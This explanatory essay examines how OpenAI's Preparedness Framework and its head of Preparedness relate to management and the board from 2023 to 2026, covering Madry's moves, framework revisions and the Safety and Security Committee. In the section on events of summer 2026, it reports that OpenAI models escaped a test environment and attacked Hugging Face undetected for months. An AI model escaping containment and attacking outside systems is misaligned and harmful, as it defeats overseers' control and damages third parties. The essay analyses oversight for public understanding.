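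2. The Safety Advisory Group, which brings together experts from across the company, assesses the evidence. If its chair accepts the score, OpenAI must not release the model as it stands and must protect it from thieves, in this case probably foreign disinformation groups. The Preparedness team works out safeguards with other teams, and the chair sends management a recommendation, with a copy to the board.
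3. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision.
4. The board gets the documents without having to ask for them. It may reverse the decision or order a different course.
5. The team keeps testing the model. Before release, an outside auditor confirms that the safeguards have brought the risk down to medium, if OpenAI can find a qualified auditor.

Everyone agrees with the team in this example and in OpenAI's other one, where the team forecasts that a model will reach the critical level in cybersecurity within six months.

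A more revealing case is one in which the chief executive thinks the persuasion score is wrong and wants to release the model. The head of Preparedness has no veto and no formal right of appeal. The Safety Advisory Group can't hold up the release either, because management may decide without it (OpenAI says explicitly that the group cannot "filibuster"). The rule against releasing high-risk models still applies, but the chief executive has the final say within the company on whether this model is high-risk, so only the board could stop the release.

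The board should at least learn of the disagreement, though the documents differ slightly on how. Under the framework, the team's monthly report goes to both management and the board. In OpenAI's own summary, quoted in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports and sends them "concurrently to Leadership and the Board of Directors". Reuters' *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023) describes the same route. Under either version, the chief executive cannot simply withhold bad news from the board. But if the reports go through the group, they go through people appointed by management, though in consultation with the board. Management could also make the reports less frequent.

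The framework does not specify who appoints or can remove the head of Preparedness. By default, management would make these decisions, as it does for most employees.

### What the framework would have changed in November

If the framework had existed in November 2023, the directors would mainly have had better information, because monthly reports from Madry's team would have given them a source on safety other than Altman. But reports on risk scores might not have mentioned the incidents McCauley listed, such as the unreviewed GPT-4 test in India.

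The framework would have added much less to the directors' power. They could already dismiss the chief executive, so they could presumably have ordered him not to release a model. They would still have been free to fire Altman without consulting Madry, and the framework has no procedure for when the board stops believing the chief executive. No one has reported that an OpenAI model was over one of these thresholds that week.

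The board's right to overrule management is also less useful if the staff side with management, as they did after Altman's removal. A board that blocked an important release could face similar pressure. It could resist that pressure much more easily if the company's own expert on catastrophic risk publicly supported it, but Madry, who held that role in November 2023, left with Altman.

### Madry's removal in July 2024

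The post came closest to being a check on management in May 2024, when OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee to advise the full board on critical safety decisions. Its original members were several directors, including Altman, and five senior employees, according to the newsletter Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. The five included Madry and Pachocki, who had just replaced Sutskever as chief scientist. The head of Preparedness now had a seat alongside directors, but one of those directors was Altman, his chief executive.

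This lasted about two months. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Madry to a research job. (Some reports from 2026 put the move a year too late. AIChief's *Aleksander Madry Exits OpenAI*, for instance, relays a story from The Verge and dates the move to "last summer".)

The Information broke the news under a headline that OpenAI was removing Madry. Management had told staff that he would have a "bigger role within the research organization", working on reasoning, but a person who saw the announcement thought the new job looked much less prominent than the old one. Altman replied on X that Madry was working on a new and very important project. Kaur and Biswas report in Reuters's *OpenAI assigns new project to AI safety leader Madry in revamp* that Altman called the change "part of unifying our safety work". OpenAI also told CNBC that Madry would still do core safety work, according to NBC Connecticut.

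These accounts agree that management took Madry off the job but disagree about whether this was a demotion. Altman knew how important the project was, but he had an obvious reason to talk it up. The Information relied on one unnamed person's impression of a staff announcement. Reasoning did turn out to matter a great deal to OpenAI. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) credits "reasoning advances" with letting the company release better models more often. Madry may well have gained influence over research while losing it over safety.

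A former senior employee told Obsolete that Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety-focused role "who was empowered at all". If so, the power seems to have belonged to Madry more than to the post, and executives could end it with a message to staff. None of these accounts mentions the board approving the change.

### Madry's successors and the revised framework

Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng, who ran the Safety Systems team, took over Preparedness. Tejal Patwardhan, presumably the "Tejal" who was one of Madry's first two colleagues there, was to manage much of the work. Quiñonero Candela had left the post by April 2025, and OpenAI spread the work across several teams. OpenAI then seems to have had no single head of Preparedness until February 2026, when it hired Dylan Scandinaro from its competitor Anthropic. Testing presumably continued, but management could hardly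 have left the post empty for ten months if the board had been relying on it as a check.

OpenAI also revised the framework in April 2025. The chief executive or a designate still decides, and the board can still reverse the decision, with the Safety and Security Committee doing the oversight on its behalf. However, the new decision rules weaken the links between the Preparedness team and the board:

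- The team no longer has a named part in decisions, and its monthly report to the board is gone.
- In 2023 OpenAI promised the board documents without its having to ask. Now the committee gets "visibility into processes" and can require reports from management.
- Management appoints the Safety Advisory Group, and OpenAI has dropped the line about consulting the board.

Persuasion is no longer a tracked category either, so the model in the worked example would not go through this process. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through other policies, such as its ban on using its tools for political campaigning.

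The 2025 rules are shorter than the 2023 ones, but OpenAI may still do some of the things it cut, such as giving the committee a monthly report. However, a head of Preparedness who wanted to insist on reaching the board can no longer cite the rules, as was possible under the 2023 text.

### The 2026 reorganisation

In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research teams. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, now vice-president of research and safety. Chen's reason was that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.

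This is a reasonable argument. A separate team that sees a model only when it is nearly finished can do little except ask for a delay, and by then a delay is expensive. Staff who work on the model from the start can change how OpenAI trains it. They are also likely to know more about what it can do.

Critics answer that safety staff inside a research department have less independence and find it harder to delay or block a product, because their boss is also responsible for getting the model built. Some of them had worked at OpenAI. Leike, who had co-led Superalignment, wrote when he left in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher there, told Fortune that year that half of the company's safety staff had left within several months. People leave jobs for many reasons, and both men had fallen out with OpenAI, so the departures are only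 rough evidence of how much influence safety staff had, but both men had firsthand knowledge of the company. Their complaints date from before the merger, when safety teams were more separate, which suggests that separation alone had not given those teams much influence.

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. Engadget relayed the story in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when The Next Web added this denial to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model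 risks* (2026).

In both accounts, different people are responsible for different risks, and the disagreement is over whether they still count as a team. No one has named a new head of Preparedness. Scandinaro held the post for about five months before moving to study AI that improves itself. Madry's old post therefore seems to have disappeared, even if the team survives, and Jain has the nearest equivalent. If the July structure still holds, Jain reports to Glaese, which probably puts at least two managers between the head of safety and Altman.

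Events that summer give each side some support. Weeks before the reported split, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The Next Web reported that the breakout went on for months before anyone caught it. The Preparedness team still existed then, so having a dedicated team did not prevent it. The Next Web also points out that a central risk office can become a place where people file warnings and forget them. In early August, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because the model's hacking abilities had reached the critical level. This supports OpenAI's claim that it can restrain itself under the new structure, though the old team may have done much of the testing, and OpenAI has not said who made the decision.

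More disputes followed in October. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on the safety team, quit and argued that AI companies should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026). Within a week, ABC News reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI said it had fired them for a "breach of trust", while they accused it of putting corporate interests ahead of safety. Outsiders can't easily tell who was right, but the company can dismiss its safety researchers like any other employees, and presumably it can dismiss their boss the same way.

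### Madry's departure and return

Madry left OpenAI in May 2026 to start a venture on the economic effects of AI. In October he announced on X that he was coming back. Duran San Juan (2026) reports the posts in a Spanish-language Infobae article, *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa*. Madry wrote that his time away had turned out to be more like a sabbatical. He said that when he left, he had thought the most important thing was to make AI more useful to people, but that progress had since entered a different phase and safety now had to be a central priority.

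Pachocki replied that he had asked Madry to return. The two would work on how fast AI was advancing, what that implied and how it should affect OpenAI's strategy. Altman thanked Madry for agreeing to take on the safety challenges of superintelligence.

None of the three posts, as Duran San Juan quotes them, gives Madry a title or puts him back in charge of Preparedness. La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026) likewise reports only that he will work with Pachocki. The job sounds like a strategic role beside the chief scientist. That could give Madry more influence over safety than he had in 2023, when his team was three weeks old and Pachocki was not yet chief scientist. But he would have that influence within management. Executives asked him back, and none of the quoted posts mentions the board.

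### The Safety and Security Committee since the restructuring

The board's oversight has meanwhile become stronger. In September 2024 OpenAI made the Safety and Security Committee a group of directors that did not include Altman, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI (2025) told governments before the Paris AI summit that the Safety Advisory Group made recommendations to management and that the committee oversaw major releases.

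Since the restructuring of October 2025, the committee has belonged to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Its remit covers safety and security "across all of OpenAI", including the company. Under the terms that Delaware's attorney general published for the restructuring, the committee can halt a release even when the model meets OpenAI's risk thresholds. That goes further than the 2023 framework, which gave the board a general power to reverse decisions but did not create a specialist committee to exercise it.

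The committee also gained expertise when Paul Christiano, one of the researchers considered for the board before the 2023 crisis, joined it and the Foundation's board. After the 2023 directors fell out with Altman, Sutskever was the only person they had with a comparable background in safety research. Kolter and Christiano can judge technical evidence themselves, so they depend less on a head of Preparedness to interpret it, but they still need OpenAI's staff to run the tests and hand over the results.

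### Appointment, removal and access to the board

The disagreement over the post is largely about who appoints and removes its holder. Management seems to have made every known change, from Madry's reassignment to Scandinaro's move. The board may have been consulted privately, but nobody has reported that it chose a head of Preparedness or tried to keep one. On this point the evidence clearly favours the view that the head of Preparedness answered to management.

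Madry had no guaranteed route to the directors in November 2023. A month later he gained one in writing, through the framework's monthly reports, and in May 2024 he gained a seat on the board's new committee. He lost the job that July, and by April 2025 the framework no longer included the reports. The current rules let any employee raise concerns about violations, but they don't give the person in charge of catastrophic risk a way to reach the board without going through the chief executive.

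The head of Preparedness would be a much stronger check if the committee had to approve their removal, or if they regularly briefed Kolter without Altman present. OpenAI does not appear to have published a rule requiring either for Jain.
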